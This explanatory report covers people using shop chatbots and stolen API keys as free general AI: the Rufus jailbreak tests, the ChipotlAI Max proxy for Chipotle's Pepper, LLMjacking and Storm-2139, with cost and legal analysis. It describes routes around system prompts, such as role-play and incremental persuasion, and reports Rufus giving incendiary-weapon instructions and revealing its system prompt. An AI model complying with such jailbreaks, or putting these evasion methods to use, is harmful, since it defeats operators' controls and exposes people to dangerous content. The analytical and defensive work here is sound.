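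The best-known exchange with the same chatbot was a joke at the dealer's expense. Chris Bakke, a software developer, instructed the chatbot to end every reply by saying that the reply was a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of at least $58,195. Unlike White, who got a program he could use, Bakke didn't get any computation he needed.

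### Three routes to the model

White seems to have used the simplest method, an off-topic request that no instruction forbids. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a typical system prompt reads something like "You are a helpful customer service agent." A model with only that instruction breaks no rule by writing a script, and the user overrides nothing by asking for one. Fullpath has not published its system prompt, so the chatbot may have had a rule to discuss only cars and failed to follow it. Even then, White made a plain request and did not try to talk the model out of the rule.

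The second route is to persuade the model to do unrelated work that the operator has told it to refuse in the system prompt. A user might present a programming task as part of a purchase, or ask the model to play a character who has no such restriction. Others get the model to make a small exception first, then widen it over several messages. This kind of persuasion fits Fast Company's April 2026 definition of prompt injection as input crafted to override an operator's hidden rules.

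Persuasion can work because the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but training only makes a model likely to follow it. An unusual message can still lead the model to follow the user instead.

The third route is to send requests directly to the service behind the chat window. When a visitor presses "send", the web page passes the message to the operator's server, which runs the model and returns the answer. A program can send the same request without the page, so other software can use the model automatically. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a programming interface. The projects contained 1,588 connections to AI services, and 83% of these sent requests directly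 to the service. Half rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history to suit a service designed for chat.

This may break the operator's terms of use, but it does not by itself override the model's instructions. If the operator's server adds the system prompt, the model still receives it, so the outsider must find a request that the prompt allows or get the model to ignore the prompt. If the web page supplies the system prompt, the outsider's program can leave it out.

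CIO's article is too broad in describing free-riding in general as essentially a form of prompt injection. Only persuasion clearly involves getting a model to disregard an instruction. If an operator's system prompt never mentions off-topic requests, users who make them have no instruction to bypass, and the operator might stop many casual free-riders by adding one.

### What researchers showed about Rufus

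Amazon launched Rufus, a shopping assistant in its app and on its website, in 2024. In early 2026, Rufus became the main example of a chatbot that people used as free general AI, though much of the evidence cited for this is older than it looks. Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026.

*Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) describes tests of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, by Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The tests began after a post of July 9, 2024, showed Rufus answering questions unrelated to products. Rufus gave the researchers instructions for making an incendiary weapon when they simply asked. It refused other questions, but inconsistently. When they asked for a T-shirt and acid, it declined to help with the T-shirt and listed places to buy acid. They also got it to reveal its system prompt and security instructions, and afterwards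 it answered questions it had refused.

Tenable, another security company, reported similar problems to Amazon on August 20, 2024. Its *Amazon Rufus AI* describes how researchers got advice on buying alcohol as a minor and help choosing a political party. Amazon acknowledged the report and said it had already found the problem, but it had not fixed it when Tenable published its findings.

Fast Company dated these results to between late 2025 and early 2026, more than a year too late. It also wrote that the exploit ran up hefty processing costs. Dror and Lanyado had said only that this kind of misuse can do so, and they did not measure any costs.

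AWS News' summary *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers* (November 2025) says that Amazon had moved Rufus from its own language model to a combination of several. The 2024 tests may have involved a different model from the one people were using in 2026.

### What users claimed, and what Amazon has said

The later claims come mostly from forums and social media. According to Fast Company, Reddit users said in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude and that Amazon blocked general use with a simple keyword filter. Some said they had argued the assistant out of its role and could then use the model without restrictions. On March 6, 2026, a post on X recommended Amazon's assistant as a way to use Claude for free. The post showed the assistant correctly answering a question about turning readings from a robot's touch sensors into digital data.

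Journalists who tried this got mixed results. *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, in Tom's Hardware, reports only one clear success despite its title, when Rufus explained how two families of computer chips differ. Rufus began answering a question about whether the AI bubble would burst but stopped partway, and the other attempts failed. A reader pointed out that comparing chips is a reasonable request for a shopping assistant. CIO said it had reproduced the misuse of Amazon's chatbot. The examples then circulating included code for the Fibonacci sequence and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

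Forum users also disagreed about which model Rufus used. Some thought it was Amazon's own Nova, most said Claude, and one Reddit user argued for Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Claude Sonnet. The same user called Rufus extremely hard to break and not worth the effort.

Amazon says that Rufus uses Claude Sonnet, Nova and a custom model trained on its store's data, and that a router chooses among them for each query. Its engineers add that smaller, faster models can handle simple product questions. The Reddit users were therefore right that Claude was involved, but an off-topic question might go to any of the models, so users could not count on getting "free Claude". The answer alone is weak evidence of which model produced it.

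It is also hard to say which requests were off-topic. Amazon gives "What's the weather in Rome in April?" as an example of a question Rufus can handle, and advertises help with buying ingredients for a favorite pasta recipe. By that standard, the bolognese recipe was probably within the assistant's purpose, but the Fibonacci program was not.

### What free-riders add to the bill

Kale estimated that an ordinary customer-service exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short program easily produces more than 2,000 and costs roughly ten times as much. He warned that a company's AI budget could have "a material hole" blown in it if free-riders made up 5% of traffic.

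To check this, let f be the share of sessions that are free-riding and r the cost of one such session as a multiple of a normal one. Compared with the same number of normal sessions, the bill grows by a factor of

1 + f(r − 1),

and free-riders account for fr / (1 + f(r − 1)) of it. With f = 0.05 and r = 10, the bill rises by 45%, and free-riding sessions make up 34.5% of it. If the free-riders are extra visitors who would never have asked a normal question, the bill is 53% higher than it would be without them.

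Gogia estimated that off-purpose or very complex queries making up 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending. To reach a quarter, each would need to cost only about four to six times as much as a normal query.

Kale's figures appear to leave out the system prompt, which can be long if it includes return policies and product details. If the prompt costs p times as much as a normal exchange, the ratio of a parasitic session's cost to a normal one's falls from r to (r + p) / (1 + p), because both sessions include the prompt.

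The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's list prices and assumes one question and one answer per session. It also assumes that every question has 50 tokens, a normal answer has 200 and a program has 2,000, and that free-riders account for 5% of sessions.

| System prompt | Normal session | Coding session | Ratio | Rise in bill | Free-riders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42¢ | 4.02¢ | 9.6 | 42.9% | 33.5% |
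| 3,000 tokens, 90% discount | 0.54¢ | 4.14¢ | 7.7 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 3,000 tokens, full price | 1.62¢ | 5.22¢ | 3.2 | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| 10,000 tokens, full price | 4.42¢ | 8.02¢ | 1.8 | 4.1% | 8.7% |

The second row shows the discount for recently processed text, which brings the result closer to Kale's. The lower rows may not reassure an operator, because the percentages shrink only when honest customers cost more to serve. A coding session costs 3.6 cents more than a normal one in every row.

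Suppose a shop handles 100,000 sessions a month with a 3,000-token prompt billed at full price. If 5,000 of those sessions are used for coding, they would cost $261 out of a total of $1,800. On a model priced like GPT-6 Luna, which costs about a fortieth as much, the coding sessions would cost around $6.50. Few companies would consider either amount a significant expense.

If the 5,000 free-riders instead each ran an hour-long coding session like the one in Anthropic's price list, using $0.50 of tokens, they would cost the operator $2,500, more than all 95,000 honest sessions combined. The operator's risk therefore depends more on whether anyone can use the chatbot for sustained work than on how many people try it once.

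Refusals also cost money. At the prices in the table's first row, the roughly 30 successful attempts to trick Fullpath's chatbot would have cost about $1.20 in total if each had produced a 2,000-token program. The other 2,970 attempts would have cost about $12.50 in total if the model itself had written each refusal at the length of a normal answer.

Some operators would pay nothing extra. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO that most large organizations either have flat-rate plans or run their own models, and said he doubted that free-riding would "break the bank".

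### Is it worth the trouble?

Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubted that shop chatbots would get many such requests, because anyone can open a free ChatGPT account, and he called a company's chatbot "probably the worst tool for this". Kale replied that free accounts soon reach their limits on complex queries, while company chatbots have no limits and run far more capable models. Some company chatbots may fit that description, but Fullpath described its model as a limited version, and Amazon sends some questions to smaller models.

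The low price of legitimate access supports St-Maurice's view. A 2,000-token program costs about four cents on Opus 5.5 and a tenth of a cent on a model priced like Luna, so an outsider saves at most a few cents per answer. The $20 subscription mentioned on Threads would buy about 500 such programs at the Opus price. A plain request can still be worth trying because it is free. Spending ten minutes persuading the chatbot to write one program is hardly worthwhile, unless the same wording keeps working or the person enjoys the challenge. Writing a program to use the service behind the chat window takes more effort at first but can be worthwhile over thousands of queries, especially if its author shares it with others.

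*This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a response to CIO's article, suggested that a company might do best to ignore free-riders and concentrate on serving its customers. That could well be right for a shop with the costs in the table, because paying engineers to prevent free-riding might cost more than the tokens.

### How common is it?

No operator appears to have published a measured rate of free-riding. Kale's and Gogia's percentages were hypothetical. Brian Levine, a security consultant, also mentioned 5% in CIO's article, but he was advising companies to build on the assumption that this share of traffic will try to get past a chatbot's restrictions. None of the three cited data.

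Fullpath counted 3,000 attempts, but the company was defending its product, and the count covers a weekend when the chatbot was famous. Horwitz said that the company's chatbots handled thousands of chats a day and that real shoppers did not behave this way.

The study by Hou and colleagues gives the best evidence of growth, but only for the third route. Of the 513 projects, 93% date from 2026, though some of that increase may be due to older projects disappearing before the researchers searched for them. Just over half of the projects used the web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, which are already general assistants. The study counts projects and connections, so it doesn't estimate what share of a shop's chats are free-riding.

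Viral posts are even less reliable, because screenshots are easy to fake. Chipotle said a post about its chatbot Pepper writing code was photoshopped. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence for a similar claim about McDonald's.

An operator could read a random sample of its chats to estimate how many are off-topic, which would take fairly little work. If 50 of 1,000 sampled chats were off-topic, the true share would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The operator would need to decide in advance what counts as off-topic, since reviewers could easily disagree about a pasta recipe or a comparison of computer chips. According to Gogia, most companies track the number of conversations, total tokens and overall cost, but very few record what the tokens were for.

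## Chipotle's chatbot as a free coding service

In early June 2026, programmers began sharing ChipotlAI Max, an open-source project that offered Pepper, the support chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, as a free coding assistant. Two months earlier, a Chipotle spokesperson had said that Pepper could not write code. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether it could.

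### From burrito orders to Python

Chipotle launched Pepper on Facebook Messenger in June 2020 to take orders. The bot asked for the customer's location, found the nearest restaurant and went through the order step by step, according to Marketing Dive. Customers could also say what they wanted in ordinary language. By 2026, Pepper was also answering support questions on Chipotle's website.

Posts about Pepper writing Python went viral on March 12 and 13, 2026, according to the ChipotlAI Max project page, which nigelgutzmann quotes in *Chipotlai Max*. The humor page *chatbot Memes* describes one widely shared image, in which a customer wants help reversing a linked list before ordering food. Pepper supplies a complete program and then goes back to asking about burritos. A linked list is a chain of items that each point to the next, and reversing one is a common exercise in programming job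 interviews. *linked list Memes*, another page on the same site, had described the image by March 16.

CIO magazine looked into the image for its April 9 article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*. Chipotle declined an interview, but its external communications manager, Sally Evans, said by email that someone had photoshopped the post and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code." Chipotle did not answer when CIO asked what Pepper did use and why the company thought the image was fake. The person who had apparently posted it first did not reply either. CIO described the Chipotle example as unconfirmed.

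Someone set up the ChipotlAI Max repository around the time of the denial or soon after. SourcePulse's *chipotlai-max*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, dates it to about two months before mid-June. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, published on June 4, names the software's two developers. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its servers and wrote a program that let other software do the same. He called the result "free inference via fast food". By Gizmodo's own account, Soltan had built a new way to reach the existing chatbot, though the article describes it as a new language model.

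Rob Dezendorf, a Brooklyn "creative technologist", then connected Soltan's program to OpenCode, a popular open-source coding tool, and gave the tool Chipotle's brand colors. The project got little attention until it reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on June 2. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* recorded 63 GitHub stars, which users of the code-hosting site give to projects they like. Gizmodo counted 824 two days later, and SourcePulse listed 1,230 by mid-June. Gizmodo also reported that Chipotle had quickly changed its service to block the project.

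### Can both accounts be right?

Evans and the developers disagree about what kind of software Pepper is. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project page as saying that Pepper runs on Amelia, a product of the company IPsoft, and is "not Claude, not GPT". Gizmodo also names Amelia, and contrasts Pepper with newer support bots that run on ChatGPT. The National Humanities Center's *Demonstration of Ipsoft's Amelia*, which is older, fits Evans's statement fairly well. It describes a system that recognizes what a customer wants, remembers facts and learns to apply a company's written procedures. A system that only did this could not write a program on request. But a vendor can add a generative model to an older product and keep the name, so we can't tell from the name what Pepper could do in 2026.

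Chipotle's earlier statements don't settle the matter either. In a press release about a kitchen robot, Chipotle (2022) said that its chatbot, Pepper, used artificial intelligence. But Evans denied only that Pepper used generative AI, and a program can recognize a customer's request without generating text.

Several explanations could reconcile the two accounts. Someone may have faked the March image even though Pepper could write code. Evans may have been relying on an outdated description of the software, or Chipotle may have upgraded it after she replied. Soltan's program may also have reached Pepper as advertised, but Pepper may have been bad at coding. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project "started as a joke", and the page he wrote for it is partly comedy.

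None of the later coverage describes a test. Gizmodo interviewed Dezendorf and two legal experts, but it presents the March discovery as fact and does not mention Chipotle's denial. The developer Lockhart wrote in *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI* that programmers were already using Chipotle's cloud budget to solve exercises, but seems to have taken this from the project page. Vercel and WorkOS, which sell software services to developers, cite the project as an example of stolen computing power, but neither measures any traffic.

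Chipotle has not confirmed the reported change to the service, which makes it weaker evidence. Gizmodo does not explain how it learned of the change. devday.kr's *Chipotle AI 챗봇 'Pepper'의 코딩 능력 활용*, a Korean summary of an online discussion among developers, attributes the news to the project's team. The project page still described Pepper as live when Downes quoted it on June 5, perhaps because nobody had updated the text. Even a confirmed change would not prove that Pepper could code, since a company might block automated traffic to any chatbot.

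Still, the developers' account makes the denial hard to accept in full. They published software that anyone could have tried while the connection worked, and writing it took far more effort than editing a picture. So it seems more likely than not that Pepper could write some code in the spring of 2026. We can't tell how good the code was, which model wrote it or whether the March image was genuine.

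### The McDonald's image and what would count as proof

A nearly identical claim about McDonald's spread in April. One post advised readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude because "McDonald's AI is FREE." According to Fast Company, the posts and videos on Instagram all offered the same image as proof. As in the joke about Pepper, the bot debugs a customer's code and is still ready to take the order. Grok, the chatbot on X, reported 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes, but those figures don't measure how many people tried the bot.

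Fast Company's source said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were probably fake. This denial is weaker than Chipotle's because the source is unnamed, but it does at least refer to an investigation. McDonald's has not published what the investigators checked.

A screenshot or video can't settle a dispute like this, because anyone can change the text on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. A convincing test would take place on the company's own site, in front of a witness, with a newly invented problem so that nobody could have prepared the answer. Other people should also be able to get similar results in their own sessions.

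A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the operator may have since changed the bot or taken it offline, as the Chevrolet dealer did. The server's logs would be the best evidence of what the bot did on a particular day, but normally only the operator and its suppliers can read them.

| Evidence | Pepper | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Yes, but Chipotle disputes them | Yes, one image that many people reposted |
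| The company's side | A named spokesperson called the post fake without explaining why | An unnamed source cited an internal investigation |
| Live test by an outsider | None reported | None reported |
| Software that others could try | Yes, until the reported change | None reported |
| Server logs for the day | Not published | Not published |

The two cases look almost the same except for the published software, which is the main reason to take the claim about Pepper more seriously.

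### What a proxy adds to a chat window

Soltan's program is a proxy, which passes messages between two other programs and translates them where necessary. Coding tools send requests in one of a few standard formats, while a company's chat service usually has its own. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* explains that the translation has to be built only once, after which any standard coding tool can use the chatbot as if it were a commercial model. Neither developer needed stolen login details, because Pepper didn't require visitors to log in.

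The proxy makes automation possible. Someone who types a coding question into a chat window has to copy the answer into a file, run it and come back with any error message. A coding tool does all this itself, and may send dozens of requests to finish one task. Each request also includes the conversation so far. If each of n exchanges adds t tokens, the total number of tokens that the model reads is

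t(1 + 2 + … + n) = tn(n + 1)/2.

Twenty exchanges of 1,000 tokens each therefore come to 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. Even with discounts for repeated text, the operator would pay far more than for a single question and answer.

Automation also allows work that few people would do by hand. WorkOS, which sells login and security tools, says it has seen people use stolen access to summarize large collections of documents and generate fan fiction in bulk.

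Finally, many people can share one proxy. In the net-gain test, the proxy's author bears the set-up cost S, and everyone else bears only the much smaller cost of installing the software. Suppose installation takes $10 worth of a user's time. If each request saves the user four cents, roughly the price of a short program from Claude Opus 5.5, the user breaks even after 250 requests. A coding tool could send that many in a few days, while a person typing into a chat window might never send that many. If the answers are worth only GPT-6 Luna's prices, the user breaks even after 10,000 requests.

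These figures hold only if the chatbot works well as a coding model, which a proxy can't ensure. Coding tools need the model to return commands, such as opening a file or replacing a line, in an exact format. A support bot may answer only in prose, which the tool couldn't use even if a person could. No report describes finished software built with Pepper.

Sharing also makes a proxy fragile, because one change by the operator can disable every copy at once. Chipotle reportedly made such a change within two days of the project reaching the front page of Hacker News. Many people who installed it that week probably got too little use from it to justify even the small effort of installing it. Someone who used the chatbot this way without telling anyone might have kept access longer.

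Dezendorf thought the project became popular because programmers want far more AI than they can afford. dawn.fi's *Projekti käyttää ravintoloiden chatbotteja (luvatta) ilmaisina koodaajien työkaluina* (2026), a Finnish news report, says that some programmers who used to pay about €20 a month for AI suddenly faced bills of hundreds or even thousands of euros. It recommended running a model on one's own computer instead.

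The project page encouraged readers to build proxies for other companies' chatbots, such as those of Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA. There is little sign that many did. Gizmodo counted dozens of forks, or copies that others can develop separately. But SourcePulse recorded only one pull request, an offer of new code for the original project, in the 30 days to mid-June, when the project gained almost all its stars. Some people may have built proxies in their own copies without contributing them.

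### What the law may say about it

Developers who discussed ChipotlAI Max online worried that it might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits unauthorized access to protected computer systems. The legal experts Gizmodo consulted thought that highly unlikely, because Pepper was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specializes in digital privacy and cybercrime, compared the practice to taking too many free samples at Costco and pointed out that nobody had guessed a password or done anything else people normally associate with criminal hacking.

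DeMarco's argument depends on there being no barrier. If Chipotle did change its service to block the proxy, anyone who got around the change would have a weaker defense than Soltan and Dezendorf had at the start.

Chipotle could also sue for breach of its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, these forbid users to "alter or modify" the company's services, except where reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, said that rerouting the chatbot into an outside coding tool does not serve customer support, so the exception would not cover it. The developers might reply that they only sent messages to the chatbot and altered nothing on Chipotle's side. A court might also have to decide whether people who used the proxy without visiting Chipotle's website had agreed to the terms.

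Someone who only types a coding question into the chat window seems to be in a safer position, because they bypass no barrier and don't seem to have altered anything. Another clause in a company's terms might still forbid this.

Even if Chipotle won, it might recover little. Lev-Aritz said that damages are hard to quantify when a service is open to the public and the misuse has little effect on the company's costs. A rough estimate supports her. If 1,000 people had each run an hour-long coding session at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the tokens would have cost about $500, far less than a lawsuit would. The real figure could be higher or lower, because none of the reports explains how Chipotle pays for Pepper.

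Lev-Aritz thought the greater legal risk came from inviting others to copy the project. Dezendorf's page included instructions for building proxies to other companies' chatbots. She said that these instructions, together with a record of what people submitted, establish intent, which could strengthen a case under the 1986 law. Each contributor would become part of the scheme, and each new target would add a company with a reason to sue, any one of which could decide to make an example of him. A prosecutor would presumably still have to show that the access was unauthorized, so the added plaintiffs may be the more serious problem.

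Dezendorf judged his project more harshly than the lawyers did. "It's definitely not legal," he told Gizmodo. He advised others not to follow his example but said the choice was theirs. dawn.fi also called the practice very probably illegal, and at least a breach of the companies' terms, but it did not name a law or quote a lawyer.

The project page said Chipotle would "probably sue us". Chipotle had not sued by June 4, and there seems to have been no news of a lawsuit or ruling since. It may have sent a warning or settled privately without press coverage. Until a court rules on a similar case, the experts' opinions are predictions about how judges would apply a 1986 law to a chatbot that anyone can use.

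## Stolen keys, resold accounts and unapproved clients

Pepper let visitors chat without logging in, but most commercial models require a key, a long string of letters and numbers that a customer's software sends with each request. The provider bills whoever owns the key, so a thief can use it to run the model at the owner's expense. The thief can use the model as the provider sells it, without having to reprogram it or talk it out of a role.

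The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, calls it "token jacking" because some developers call keys tokens.

### How keys leak and who resells them

Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish. Thieves also get them through phishing, malicious software packages and security holes in servers. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an attack Sysdig observed in which thieves took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of a web framework. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services without generating any text. It sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error returned showed whether the credentials gave access to the model. The script also checked whether the account was recording prompts.

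Brucato found signs that the thieves planned to sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that takes a customer's request, attaches one of the stolen keys and forwards it to the provider. The customer gets the answer without seeing the key.

Unit 42 describes a large gray market of such resellers, known as transfer stations. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao and charge a fraction of the official price. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes. Many buyers are developers looking for cheap access, and some may not know where it comes from.

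Resellers can also open their own accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts that spread traffic across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms. Some of the resellers' customers are AI labs that use the answers for model copying. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these labs have no honest way to buy it there. In the net-gain test, a query is normally worth no more than the cheapest honest price, but that limit doesn't apply to a buyer who needs that particular model and can't buy it from the provider. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that many of the attacks Sysdig saw came from sanctioned countries such as Russia. Most of the requests were for role-playing, which suggests that much of the demand came from ordinary users.

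### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of a resale operation comes from a lawsuit. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the theft of keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four of the people it held responsible, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

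Microsoft says it discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's complaint alleges that the defendants built a program with a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model, and a reverse proxy that sent those requests to Azure with stolen keys. This let people who could not write code use the keys too. The complaint says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

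Three of the alleged users did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. If Microsoft is right about them, they used a paid service for ordinary work without paying for it.

ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the group scraped the keys from public websites. In the amended complaint, however, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all of them.

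Microsoft sued partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. That law seemed unlikely to cover Pepper, which anyone could use, but Microsoft says in its complaint that Azure's computers accept requests only from customers who prove their identity.

### What victims have lost

The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Brucato | A worst case calculated from prices and usage limits |
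| Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig, reported by CyberInsider | A later estimate by the same company |
| Nearly $1 million | Unit 42 | Charges before anyone found and stopped the theft |
| At least $5,000 in a year | Microsoft | The minimum loss needed to sue under the 1986 law |

Brucato's figure assumes that an attacker uses Claude 2 at the maximum rate in four cloud regions, day and night. At 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand, the daily cost is

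500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

A reseller would need a lot of customers to use that much. Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against this kind of theft, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers. Unit 42's $1 million is better evidence than the daily estimates because it comes from a real incident, though the company does not name the victim or publish the bill. Microsoft's $5,000 is almost useless for estimating the size of the theft, because the company says its investigation alone cost well over that amount.

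A stolen key can cost far more than free-riding on a shop's chatbot. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, $1 million would pay for about 25 million programs of 2,000 tokens each. A reseller can use a stolen key to handle requests from thousands of people, and no system prompt limits the model to questions about deliveries.

The key's owner normally gets the bill. Unit 42 says victims can do very little to recover the money, and the cost could bankrupt a small business. The owner may also lose the use of the model. Brucato points out that an attacker who reaches the account's usage limit blocks legitimate requests.

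### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

In 2026, Anthropic also restricted paying customers who used Claude through software it had not approved. Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) lists the monthly prices as $20 for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, formerly Max 20x. These plans limit use over a week, and in most cases over five hours, but don't charge per token. They include Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

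OpenCode, the harness that Dezendorf connected to Pepper, also let people use their Claude subscriptions. A harness is software that sends requests to a model and carries out the actions the model returns. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, OpenCode got access by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

Anthropic blocked this on January 9, 2026. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account, says the change came without notice and affected several other tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said unauthorized harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. According to VentureBeat, users often blamed the model when these tools failed.

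In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work through messages, files and websites by itself. The company said it would extend the policy to other harnesses. In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), it said the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Subscribers could still use OpenClaw if they paid for the extra usage. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, or a full refund.

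Many users objected. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product and then locking out open source. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) also quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who replied that the change was "more about engineering constraints" and that he had contributed code to make OpenClaw more efficient.

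Both sides had a commercial interest, since Steinberger had joined OpenAI. Anthropic allowed the tools at a metered price instead of banning them, which is consistent with Cherny's explanation. But the policy also gave Claude Code a price advantage over its competitors, so both cost and competition may have motivated it.

The rules then became harder to follow. Anthropic planned to stop counting automated use, including use through third-party tools, against plan limits on June 15 and to charge it to a monthly credit at full metered prices instead, but it paused the change that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps still drew from subscription limits "for now". Yet a user's complaint from July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), quotes a warning in another coding tool that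 such use is billed per token, and the user found that the tool did bill him that way.

In October, Anthropic added monthly credits of $100 to the $100 plan and $200 to the $200 plan. 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, calculates that $100 buys 5 million output tokens from Opus 5.5. It says subscribers can spend the credit in any third-party tool that accepts a Claude key. That gives them an approved way to use other tools, but only up to the value of the credit.

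### Why a flat price depends on typical use

Let P be the monthly price of a plan and u what a subscriber's usage would cost at metered prices. If serving one dollar's worth of metered usage costs the provider k dollars, it earns

P − ku

from that subscriber. VentureBeat quotes a Hacker News user who estimated that a month of coding could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens. Suppose that heavy users of a $200 plan reach $1,000, that typical users reach $150, and that k is 0.5. The provider earns $125 from each typical user and loses $300 on each heavy one, so it breaks even when 29% of subscribers are heavy users.

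If the provider's machines are already full, every token a subscriber uses is one the provider can't sell at the metered price. Then k is effectively 1, and the plan stops paying for itself once about 6% of subscribers are heavy users. The typical usage and both values of k are assumptions, but the calculation shows why Cherny could describe a pricing problem as a shortage of capacity.

The $1,000 estimate was for Claude Code, which Anthropic allows, so an approved client can produce the same loss. An unapproved client matters mainly if it makes heavy use more common. An agent that works overnight can use up an allowance that a person would rarely exhaust. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* states that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". A subscriber could fairly answer that they are entitled to use their full allowance, and that the company should lower the limit if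 it can't afford for people to reach it.

The client can also change how much the same work costs. The discount for repeated text applies only when a request begins exactly like a recent one. A 90% discount would cut the cost of reading in the earlier example of 20 exchanges from 210,000 full-price tokens to the equivalent of 39,000. A client that keeps changing the beginning of the conversation could lose the discount and make reading more than five times as expensive. Cherny's contributions to OpenClaw were meant to help its requests get the discount more often.

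### What gives the wrong user away

A provider can look for a sudden rise in volume, requests from a new location, or a customer's first use of an expensive model. Unit 42 advises customers to set alerts for large departures from their normal usage. These checks work best for a stolen key, because new requests can be compared with the owner's past usage. A hydra cluster has no legitimate past usage to compare with, and it spreads its traffic across accounts so that no single one has to stand out.

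The name that client software usually sends with each request is weaker evidence, because the software can send a false one, as OpenCode did. Unit 42's list of warning signs includes the default name sent by programs written in Go, a common programming language, so blocking every request with that name would also stop many honest customers.

Brucato published a detection rule that looks for the invalid requests thieves use to test a key. It flags any request to Amazon's model service that fails because it is invalid, so a developer who mistypes a setting will trigger it too. It can still give warning before the thief has run up a bill.

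Azure's abuse monitoring scans for harmful prompts and images and for patterns of repeated misuse, and authorized employees can review what it flags. Microsoft found the alleged Storm-2139 thefts because someone was making prohibited content. The three users who apparently made nothing prohibited would have been much harder to find this way.

None of these companies' reports gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's filters did raise false alarms during the January block, automatically banning some subscribers by mistake. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that the company lifted all the mistaken bans it knew of but does not give their number. Some customers canceled their subscriptions over the restrictions.

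Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers if resellers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to resellers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest customers. It will flag 950 resellers and 999 honest customers. Immediately banning every flagged account would hurt more honest customers than resellers, and some of those customers may depend on the model for their work.

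Providers can respond less drastically. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists warnings and slower service as well as suspension and termination. Microsoft says it emails Azure customers about confirmed abuse and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. When Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts, it cited fraud and abuse as its reason for keeping the limit on newer accounts until they completed identity verification.

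### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Customers can reduce their losses without detecting the thief. If a thief spends r dollars an hour, the key works for T hours after the theft, and the account has a spending cap of B dollars, the loss is at most

min(rT, B).

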